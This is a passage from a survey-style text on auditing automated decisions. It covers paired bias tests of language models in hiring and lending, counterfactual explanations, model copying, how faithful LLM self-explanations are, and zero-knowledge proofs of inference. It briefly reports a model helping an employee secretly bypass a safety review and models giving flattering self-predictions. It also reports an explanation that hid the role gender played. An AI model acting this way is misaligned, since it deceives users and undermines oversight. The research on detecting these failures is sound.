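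Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real US job postings. The members of each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The other pairs contain no information about the gap, so McNemar's test uses only these two counts, b and c:

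χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The result is about 186. If names made no difference, it would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The gap was 2.12 percentage points. None of the models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

Candidates in this test were judged one at a time. When a model chooses between two résumés, their order can affect the choice. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found this in their own tests in *Can AI Judge You?*, and they cite an earlier audit in which ties and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects being measured. Auditors who compare candidates side by side should therefore present every pair in both orders.

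Paired tests can also check the reasons for a decision. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They gave each application twice to four small language models, once with its real neighbourhood and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area, and kept the applicant's finances the same. Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points.

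The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited the uninformative reason "other" for 51.3% of the minority-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the White-neighbourhood versions. A model trained further on financial text often cited credit history, and did so more for minority neighbourhoods in several comparisons. The applications contained no credit history, so anyone who controls the whole input can show that such a reason is unfounded.

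This wasn't a test of any lender's live system. Agarwal and colleagues also note that the applications lacked credit scores and employment records, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood than they otherwise would have.

Auditors of live systems have to deal with noise they can't control. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, collected quotes for 7,680 driver profiles from an Italian car-insurance comparison site. They submitted the profiles in random order and included pairs of identical queries to measure the noise. In 98% of these control pairs, the cheapest quotes were within €5 of each other. None of the pairs that differed only in whether the driver was born in Morocco or Milan came that close, and the driver born in Morocco was quoted a median of €125 more. Between men and women, 89% of pairs were within €5 and the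 median difference was zero.

The birthplace effect is far too large to be noise. It is harder to say who caused it, because the cheapest quote depends on both each insurer's prices and which insurers make that driver an offer.

### One explanation instead of 300 pairs

Bordt and colleagues argued that an auditor with query access doesn't need explanations. Yadav and colleagues showed that explanations can save her a great deal of work, provided they are true. Their auditor has to find out whether a particular feature ever affects the provider's decision. She knows what type of model the provider uses, but not its parameters. When she submits an input of her choice, the provider returns the decision and an explanation produced by an agreed method.

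For a linear model, one counterfactual is enough if it is the nearest by Euclidean distance, because the shortest path to a flat boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the score is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, then

x − x' = λw, where λ = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖²

A feature with zero weight therefore stays the same, and every other feature changes.

The loan example confirms this. Measured in median absolute deviations, the applicant's Euclidean-nearest counterfactual adds 0.872 units of income and 1.047 of tenure and removes 0.872 units of debt. Dividing by 1.744 gives 0.5, 0.6 and −0.5, which are the model's weights in those units. The auditor doesn't know 1.744, so she learns the weights only up to scale, but she can still see that the model uses all three features and that a unit of tenure counts 1.2 times as much as a unit of income.

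The method fails if the lender measures distance differently. Under summed distance, the nearest counterfactual is (30, 7, 6), which changes only the years in the job. An auditor who applied the same rule would conclude that the model ignores income and debt, when it uses both. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that under summed distance, every linear model has a nearest counterfactual that changes only one feature. The auditor can infer from the letter that no other feature has a larger weight, but not whether the other weights are zero.

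Two ordinary queries would correct the mistake. Lowering income by €1,000 from (30, 7, 6) leads the lender to refuse the application, and so does raising debt by €1,000.

A rule that stops the search from changing a feature, such as the applicant's sex, causes a similar error. If the boundary is curved, one counterfactual shows only the boundary's direction at that point.

For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues use a different kind of explanation, the path of questions that led to the decision. If the feature appears in the path, the auditor stops. Otherwise she changes the answer to one question so that the next query follows a different branch. In the worst case the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree, but their experiments usually needed far fewer. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs.

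| Data and feature tested | Questions and end points in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Explanations helped most where random pairs rarely revealed the feature's influence. On the forest data, random testing was already quick. The two methods test slightly different things, because a tree can split on sex and still give the same decision for either sex. A careful auditor would therefore follow up with a paired test.

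Anchors, which describe a region of inputs that get the same decision, may not help an auditor at all, because a provider can truthfully choose regions that tell her nothing she couldn't infer from the decision itself. With more typical anchors, she needed less than half as many queries on the income data to estimate the weights equally well.

### When the provider lies

All these reductions in the number of queries depend on the provider answering truthfully. Queries can't reveal that a provider is answering all of them from a different model, so Yadav and colleagues suggest that the provider give its model to a trusted third party, which would answer the queries instead.

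A provider might also give true decisions but false explanations, perhaps because the auditor already knows some past decisions and would notice if the provider changed them. The auditor can still test a counterfactual's validity with one query. To test its minimality, Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling random points closer to the original input than the counterfactual is. If one of them gets a different decision from the original input, it becomes the new candidate for the closest counterfactual, and the auditor samples again within the smaller distance.

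Suppose the lender falsely claims that (60, 2, 6), which is 3 units away, is the applicant's nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance. Ignoring impossible values such as negative debt, the model approves about one in seven of the points within 3 units, so the auditor would soon expose the claim. Finding the true minimum of 1.62 units takes longer. Once her best candidate is 1.7 units away, the model approves only about one in 575 of the points closer than that. With dozens of features, even exposing the false claim could take an enormous number of queries, and Yadav and colleagues accept that their procedure won't always work well.

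Checking explanations can take more queries than the explanations save. The number of samples an auditor needs to estimate how often an anchor is wrong, to within a margin Δ, grows with 1/Δ², while the number needed for random paired testing for effects of that size grows only with 1/Δ. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without anchors if the provider is likely to lie. Checking is more worthwhile for counterfactuals in a linear model, because a few paired tests around x' can catch many false explanations.

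### Practical limits

An auditor can't always set the features she wants to test. If the lender gets debt figures from a credit bureau, an applicant can enter a different income but not a different debt. An invented applicant would have no credit file. Wachter and colleagues mention that the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale proposed letting consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effects. This would solve the problem for people with a real file.

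Researchers can sometimes get the lender's data instead. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) used loan records from a large US online lending platform that included every feature in the platform's underwriting model. It found that the model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. Few outsiders have such records, and records alone don't show what the model would have decided if an application had been different.

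Realistic test cases can also involve real people by accident. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) audited commercial AI systems using fictitious résumés. The invented candidates had Gmail addresses made from their first and last names. Such addresses could belong to real people, so the author withdrew the original dataset from public access.

If an applicant tests a lender by repeatedly applying in her own name, the tests themselves could count against her. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, recent credit enquiries raised an applicant's risk score.

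Websites may also block tests. Rondina and colleagues spread their automated queries over many internet addresses, but the comparison site still blocked them, so the team had to collect some quotes by hand and drop several values they had wanted to test, such as 18-year-old drivers and residents of Rome. Terms of service may also forbid automated queries.

The system may change during a slow test. At ten applications a day, 300 pairs would take two months, and the lender might retrain its model in that time. Submitting the two applications in a pair one after the other, in random order, makes an update between them unlikely. Control pairs like those in the Italian study show how much the answers drift anyway.

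These precautions don't help when the decision came from a model the lender has replaced. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, the successor to GPT-3.5-turbo, slightly favoured Black names, and the later GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant preference, so auditing one model would not have reliably shown how the others behaved.

### Auditing and copying

An explanation gives a competitor who wants to copy a model the same information it gives an auditor. Copying the loan model takes about 60 ordinary queries, but someone who knows how the lender scales the features can do it with one Euclidean-nearest counterfactual. Because this counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, it reveals the constant as well as the relative weights.

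The choice of distance strongly affects how much counterfactuals reveal about the model. According to Otto and colleagues, copying a linear model with three features takes one counterfactual under Euclidean distance but generally four under summed distance. If the lender adds a known safety margin, anyone copying the model must pair each counterfactual with an ordinary query, which doubles these numbers. A lender that wants to protect its model therefore has a reason to prefer summed distance, which also misled the auditor about income and debt.

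Attackers can also use counterfactuals to copy more complicated models. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that optimal counterfactuals make it possible to copy decision trees and tree ensembles efficiently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, describes a copy that agreed with the original model on about 93% of cases in the Adult income data after 1,000 queries. The attacker knew only how each feature was distributed. Giving several diverse counterfactuals per query made copying easier, although such sets are often more useful to applicants than a single answer.

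In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed a compromise in which providers would run "auditing APIs", interfaces through which individuals or outside auditors could request counterfactuals or perhaps compute their own. Providers would have to either keep the model that made each decision or compute the counterfactuals at the time of the decision, and their terms of service would have to allow this kind of testing. Wachter and colleagues left open who would pay.

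Wachter and colleagues expected reasonable limits on the number of counterfactuals to protect trade secrets. But as with caps on ordinary queries, a limit tight enough to protect a simple model would also rule out the hundreds of paired queries needed to look for discrimination. They also acknowledge that counterfactuals alone don't supply the statistical evidence for that. It would make more sense to give applicants a few queries about their own cases and auditors many more under a duty of confidentiality.

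The software for such an interface has existed for years. By 2020, the company CognitiveScale had built a toolkit based on Sharma and colleagues' genetic algorithm. Given a suitable dataset, it computes counterfactuals and fairness scores for any model it can query over the web. But it is intended for the model's developer, who can share the results with the people affected.

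## When a language model explains itself by counterfactuals

A language model can produce a counterfactual without any search software. Suppose a clinician asks a model about a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, and it predicts a high risk of heart disease. When she asks what would have changed the prediction, it answers that it would have predicted a low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, which gives this example, calls this a self-generated counterfactual explanation.

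The model writes this answer the same way it writes any other text, so nothing guarantees that it is valid or minimal. But anyone with query access can test its validity by entering the same patient with a blood pressure of 110. The test needs a fresh conversation, because the earlier prediction could influence the new one.

### Too far, or not far enough

Testing minimality is usually much harder, but the same 2025 study made it possible by using tables with few possible rows. Its income data has only two features, age (80 values) and education (24 levels), so there are 1,920 possible people. The researchers asked each model for a prediction about every one, which gave them the model's whole decision boundary and let them look up the nearest counterfactual for any person. They did the same with 1,600 possible houses and 1,936 possible heart patients, each described by up to four features.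 They tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The study uses Gower's distance, which expresses each feature's change as a fraction of its range and averages the fractions. The excess distance is how much farther away the model's counterfactual is than the nearest valid one, on a scale where 1 is the whole span of the data. Suppose the features are age and education, and a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old. It gives age 50, with the same education, as a counterfactual that would have changed its prediction to high. Ages in the data span 79 years, so the distance is (20/79 + 0) / 2, or about 0.13. If the nearest valid counterfactual was age 38 with the same education, the minimum distance was 0.05 and the excess distance is 0.08.

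The researchers first asked the models simply for a counterfactual, then separately for the smallest change that would work.

| Result | Asked freely | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Average validity, income data | 97.14% | 36.30% |
| Nearest counterfactual found, average over all models and data | 2.89% | 14.9% |
| Validity for o3 | 100% on all three datasets | About 40% |
| Average excess distance for o3 (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

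When free to choose any counterfactual, the models mostly made changes so large that they were almost certain to alter the prediction. To get a predicted house price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) in 46% of cases. This is like telling the loan applicant that she would have been approved with an income of €1 million.

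When asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one too small to cross the boundary, as if the lender had told her that €10,000 more would be enough when it was not. The small excess distances in the last column are calculated only from the valid answers, which tended to come from cases already close to the boundary. No model found the nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

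Changes in the wording of the question do not explain most of the invalid counterfactuals that Llama 3.3 70B produced on the income data. When the researchers tested 50 versions of the prompt, 91.4% of these counterfactuals stayed invalid under every version. The model's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around its decision boundary.

Arithmetic wasn't the main problem either. When the researchers asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, the three models trained to reason at length were right at least 98% of the time, yet they did no better at finding counterfactuals. The remaining possible cause is poor self-prediction, the ability to tell how one would answer a different question. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, one of these models, DeepSeek-R1 70B, never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote about the boundary of some external model that it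 couldn't examine. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

This is good evidence that these seven models couldn't predict their own decisions precisely, even in tables much simpler than a credit file. The evidence about the cause is weaker because the 91.4% figure and the reasoning samples each come from one model on one dataset. Much more capable models have since replaced all seven, so the percentages can't be applied to current systems.

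### Longer texts and larger models

In the closest later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) used text instead of tables. They asked ten open models to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, then to edit each text just enough to change their own answer. Larger models succeeded more often, and the share of edits that worked was about 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in size. But these models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are also old by now, and the study couldn't measure excess distance because nobody can list every possible review. It is therefore still unknown whether the best current models can find the nearest counterfactual.

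Kalyvas and colleagues also found that an explanation can look better while becoming less accurate. In one version of the test, the model had to name the words that had led to its prediction before changing them. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with passages that human annotators had marked as important, so a reader would probably prefer them, but they changed the model's answer less often.

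A provider can have the model revise its first counterfactual, or ignore it and use one of the query-based searches instead. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) note that counterfactuals written in a single pass often fail, and they have the model revise them using feedback such as its confidence and which words mattered most to its prediction. A provider that sends an applicant an untested self-explanation has skipped a check that takes one query.

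### Predicting the next answer

Most explanations from language models are ordinary prose and don't name a changed input, so there is no x' to test. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed testing explanations for counterfactual simulatability, which is whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation is precise if the model does say so, even though that answer is false.

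In one example, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a BLT, which contains bacon, in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly wouldn't be hard to find. On yes/no questions like these, readers' expectations matched GPT-4's answers 81% to 84% of the time, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the answer. How convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.012) with its precision, the share of readers' expectations that matched the model's answers.

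A score of 81% may owe little to the explanation, though. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that readers may be relying on their own knowledge of the world. Later tests deal with this by asking for two predictions, one without the explanation and one with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

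gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader predicts 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the reader's errors.

This study, also led by Harry Mayne, reaches a more favourable conclusion than his study of decision boundaries. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven tabular datasets. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Other language models served as the reader. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 36.5%.

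The two results are compatible. To find a minimal counterfactual, a model has to locate the exact point where its decision switches. An explanation such as "his age raises the risk" can help a reader predict many nearby answers without identifying that point. Conversely, the largest house in the data is a valid counterfactual but does little to help a reader predict how the model would treat an ordinary house.

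Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Gender had affected the decision, but the explanation left it out, much as Bob's letter to Alice did. A single paired query revealed the omission.

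How much an explanation seems to help also depends on the reader. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used two language models as readers. They found that explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points but the stronger model's by only about 15. The stronger model could already predict more answers without help. The gains also varied with how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions. A provider that reports a high score should therefore say who the readers were and what they had to predict.

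### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

An explanation can help a reader even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Models therefore had some advantage in explaining themselves, but another model could provide most of the useful information.

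Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested a broader kind of self-knowledge and found almost none. They asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Across situations, the predicted and measured rates had a correlation of just 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Predictions about "you" were also more flattering, averaging 15 percentage points lower for harmful behaviour than predictions about AI agents in general. Larger, newer models were not detectably better, although the study couldn't rule out a small improvement.

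Researchers disagree about what the small advantages in other studies mean. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to predict their own behaviour do so better than other models trained on the same task. Some take this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Critics reply that models generally predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined tests in which models had to predict labels derived from their own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well, so those tests didn't require introspection.

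An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute. If a model's explanation is that its answer would change at a blood pressure of 110, she needs to know whether the answer changes at that value.

### Training models to predict themselves

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation, so poor self-prediction may partly reflect a lack of practice. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates such practice from real conversations. The system finds an odd answer, edits the prompt that produced it, and compares 30 responses to each version of the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

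Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on conversations from a source they hadn't trained on. The researchers acknowledge that such predictions aren't useful in themselves, because anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt. Training models to give open-ended explanations, which could point a reader to a cause she hadn't thought of, had mixed results.

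Success in a narrow test may not carry over to a broader one. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They rewarded models for written reasoning that let another model predict what they would answer if the cue were removed. This raised the accuracy of its predictions by 35 points for cues, but a similar method raised it by only 2 points for more general changes to the question.

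Training can also alter the behaviour the model is learning to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, that behaviour shifted, and the models' descriptions partly fitted their earlier behaviour instead. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, got a better result on a narrower task, predicting how an answer would change if one part of the prompt were removed. Where a model's old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, although all its training examples described the old behaviour. The method worked only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

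A more ambitious aim is for a model to state its whole decision rule. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Interpretability* that models trained to give certain weights to the attributes of a choice could then describe those weights accurately, and that further training improved their descriptions, even for other decisions. A lender's language model with this ability could tell our applicant that one year in her job counts as much as €6,000 of income. She could then test that claim with a few queries, without having to trust the model's account.

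### What remains hard from outside

Applications submitted to a language model often include free text, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment. An outsider can still check whether a rewritten letter changes the decision. Checking that the rewrite is minimal requires a way to measure the distance between texts, and there is no agreed measure. Deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rephrasing a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. Kalyvas and colleagues measure both the number of edits and the similarity in meaning, and they don't claim that any of their counterfactuals is the smallest possible.

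Even with an agreed measure, an outsider cannot realistically prove that a counterfactual is minimal, because there are too many alternatives to check. In a 200-word letter, replacing any one word with one of 10,000 others gives 2 million variants, and replacing any two gives about 2 trillion.

Free-text answers cause a different problem because they are harder to compare than answers like "approved" and "refused". Chen and colleagues point out that many different summaries of a document could fit the explanation "named entities are important". A reader could therefore understand the explanation perfectly and still not predict the model's summary.

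Because a language model's answers can vary, even a good explanation will sometimes fail a test. Mayne and colleagues estimated the gain for a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, that gain was only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the model's explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the errors but not most. An outsider who runs one fresh conversation can't tell whether an error is due to randomness, so she has to repeat the test.

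She may also be unable to recreate the original input. Companies usually put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review because its system prompt contained the words "direct, honest, and bold". Without that line, it stopped. Someone who saw only the employee's side of the conversation couldn't have found or tested this counterfactual. If a lender uses different system prompts for its staff's tool and its public chatbot, an applicant who tests her letter on the chatbot is in effect testing a different system.

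Providers also replace or update their models. A patient who comes back after a year to test the claim about a blood pressure of 110 may find that the model behind it is no longer available. Blandfort and Pawar warn that the commercial models they tested change over time, so they published their measurements to let others at least check the analysis. Some models are never open to outsiders. Singh and colleagues wanted to repeat an experiment in which Anthropic had altered a model's internal states and asked whether it noticed, but they had to use other models because nobody outside the company could access the original.

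## Proofs about a model that stays secret

A provider can prove some facts about a model without revealing it. For example, the provider can prove which model made a decision, something queries can't establish. These proofs require two cryptographic tools, and the provider has to start using them before a dispute arises.

A commitment is a short string that the provider computes from the model's weights and a secret random number, then publishes. It is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the weights from it, and binding, meaning the provider can't later find different weights that match it. Without the random number, a competitor could compute the commitments for millions of plausible loan formulas and look for a match.

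A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. An honest prover can always convince the checker of a true statement, and a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false one.

These proofs rely heavily on random tests. Suppose the lender counts scores in hundredths of a point, so the weights in the loan model are 5, 30 and −10 and the constant is −300. The lender claims that (30, 2, 6) scores −150 and (60, 2, 6) scores 0. The checker picks a random number, say 7, and asks for the score of the first application plus seven times the second, which is (450, 16, 48) with the constant counted eight times. The score is 2,250 + 480 − 480 − 2,400 = −150, which matches the claimed scores combined in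 the same way, −150 + 7 × 0. If the lender had falsely claimed 20 for the second score, the claimed scores would combine to −150 + 7 × 20 = −10, and the checker would see the mismatch.

A false claim can pass this test for at most one choice of random number, and real systems choose from more numbers than anyone could try. They also run the tests on committed and masked values, so the checker never sees the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses the same principle to check the large matrix multiplications in a neural network.

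### A letter with proofs attached

For the loan applicant, a protocol could work like this:

1. In January, before deciding any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. In March, it refuses her and attaches a proof that the committed weights give (30, 2, 6) a score below 0.
3. It attaches a second proof that the same weights give (60, 2, 6) a score of at least 0.
4. She compares the commitment in her letter with the published one, then checks both proofs with public software.

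The first proof shows that the model the lender committed to refused the application, and the second shows that the same model would approve the counterfactual one. The applicant learns these two decisions, but not that her score was 1.5 points below the approval threshold. Both proofs can still be checked after the lender retrains the model in June, so nobody has to query an archived copy. The lender has to make a new commitment for the retrained model.

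She has to compare the commitments because the lender could otherwise make a different one for each customer. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) calls this "model swapping". The date of the commitment also matters, because a lender that first publishes one in April, after she complains, could commit to a model it built to reproduce her refusal.

### ExpProof

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed system for proving explanations, designed in response to Bordt and colleagues' argument that explanations fail when the provider and the customer have opposing interests. The system covers LIME explanations, not counterfactuals. LIME runs the lender's model on points sampled around the applicant and fits a linear model to the results. The features with the largest weights in the linear model form the explanation.

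Repeating all of this inside a proof would be very expensive, so ExpProof changes several steps:

- The lender commits to one random number in advance, and the customer supplies another with her query. Together they determine which points LIME samples.
- The usual version of LIME gives nearby points more weight, using an exponential function. ExpProof looks up the function's values in a table or leaves the weighting out.
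- The lender fits the linear model outside the proof, then proves that the fit is close enough to the best one. It does this with a duality gap, the difference between the error of its own fit and a calculated lower limit on the error of any fit.

The joint random number also prevents one kind of cherry-picking. A lender doesn't control the seed, so it can't try ten and report the explanation it likes best. The same method would work for a counterfactual search that uses random numbers.

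Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on the Adult income data, a credit-default dataset and German credit data, which have 14 to 23 features. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and their random forests had five or six trees. For the networks, with 300 sampled points per explanation, the version they recommend took 1.17 minutes to produce a proof of about 10 kilobytes and 0.11 seconds to check it. At that speed, a lender that refuses a thousand people a day would need to run one server for almost 20 hours a day to produce the proofs.

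A second version, BorderLIME, first finds a nearby point that gets the other decision, then explains the model there. It adapts the search in Growing Spheres. It takes small steps along a few random directions and keeps the closest point that switches the decision, instead of sampling thousands of points in shells. Proofs for this version took 4.85 minutes to produce and 0.30 seconds to check.

BorderLIME finds a valid counterfactual, although ExpProof uses it only as a step towards the LIME explanation. This counterfactual usually isn't the nearest one. In the loan model, the best of five random directions would typically reach the boundary at a distance about a third greater than the minimum, and with more features the gap would be much larger.

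### What a counterfactual version would have to prove

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a system like ExpProof for counterfactuals, but researchers have built most of the parts. Validity is easy to prove because it takes a single evaluation of the model, whereas ExpProof proves 300.

To prove that a counterfactual is minimal, one must prove that no nearer input switches the decision. Researchers who study adversarial examples call this local robustness, and FairProof proves a form of it. For each customer, it certifies a distance within which the decision stays the same, whatever the values of sensitive features such as gender. Bob couldn't have given Alice such a certificate for any distance, because changing her gender alone would have switched his decision. FairProof took a little over a minute per customer on German credit data, but it works only for tiny networks with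 about 100 parameters.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster system called PANDA. It builds on CROWN, a method that calculates upper and lower limits on a network's output over a box of inputs. In the loan model, changing every feature by up to 0.93 median absolute deviations can add at most 0.93 × (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1.488 points. The applicant needs 1.5, so the lender would refuse everyone in that box.

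In a network, CROWN replaces each unit's curve with two straight lines, one never below the curve and one never above it. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 3, the upper line runs from 0 at −1 to 3 at 3, so it allows an output of 0.75 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0. This slack builds up over many units, so CROWN may fail to certify a box in which the decision never changes.

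PANDA runs CROWN outside the proof and then proves that the lines and limits are correct. It only needs to check the upper line at its two ends for a ReLU, and four points for an S-shaped unit. For an image classifier with 2.9 million parameters, a proof took just under four minutes to produce and about ten seconds to check. These times exclude the masking that makes the proofs zero-knowledge, which Zhong and colleagues expect to increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

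A lender would have to adapt PANDA to its own distance measure. The box above contains every change totalling 0.93 units or less, so PANDA's proof for the box shows only that the smallest sufficient change by summed distance is more than 0.93 units, while the true minimum is 2.5. A version that computed its limits over all changes with a given total, instead of over a box, should give a bound much closer to 2.5. PANDA also handles only feed-forward neural networks, so a lender with a tree ensemble would need a different system.

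Even then, the lender might be able to prove only that no change under 2.3 units would have been enough, while its counterfactual requires a change of 2.5 units. It could truthfully say that this change is at most 9% larger than the smallest possible one, which would give the applicant far more information than an unproven claim that the change is the smallest.

*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) explores a probabilistic alternative that uses verifiable randomness to stop a prover from choosing convenient test points. But as with random queries, testing sampled points can miss a rare approval.

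### How large can the model be?

Researchers can now prove single evaluations of far larger models than these. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the proving time for VGG-16, an image classifier, fell from 88.3 seconds in one system to 2.2 seconds in a later one. It also reports 150 seconds per token (roughly a word) for Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

Figures for language models aren't always comparable, because some systems prove only part of the computation. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves entire answers. It handles 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for the newer Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

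Proving is still far slower than running the model. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured an earlier system that took 147.7 seconds to prove an answer GPT-2 had produced in under a tenth of a second. They made proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that a computer can process in parallel. Wang adapted a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but reported proving times only for separate components, including more than two days for one matrix multiplication.

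*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered such proofs as a product, and that the cost for frontier models was still orders of magnitude too high. A lender's scoring model is usually much smaller, so cost is a weaker reason for a lender not to provide them.

A provider can also save money by proving only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to every step, then opens one path through the network for the checker. The protocol takes milliseconds, but it discloses the weights along that path. That would reveal the whole loan formula, though it reveals little of a huge network.

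### What the proofs leave open

A proof can't show that the input data were correct. If a credit bureau had wrongly reported the applicant's debt as €16,000, the lender could just as easily prove a refusal based on that figure. She would at least notice the mistake, because she needs to know the input to check the proof. The proof also covers only the committed calculation. It can't rule out that an employee had already decided to refuse her, or that she was refused under a separate rule.

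The proof also can't show that the procedure was a fair choice. A lender could commit to a distance measure that keeps tenure out of its letters, then prove that it applied the measure correctly every time. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof doesn't stop a provider from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. Detecting that would also require a proof about the training.

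Two proofs in one letter also don't show which model made other people's decisions. To show that all its decisions came from the committed model, the lender would have to attach a proof to each. Spot checks need fewer proofs. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose auditing a small fraction of a language model's answers with such proofs to detect providers that substitute a cheaper model. If a lender used another model for 5% of its decisions, an auditor who demanded proofs for 100 randomly chosen decisions would catch it more than 99% of the time. The auditor must choose the decisions after the lender has made them, because otherwise the lender could use the committed model only for those decisions.

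Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the lender has to prove statements about a rounded version of its model. In ExpProof's tests, rounding reduced accuracy by about 1%. Counterfactuals lie on or near the decision boundary, where the rounded and original versions are most likely to disagree, so the lender should make its actual decisions with the rounded version.

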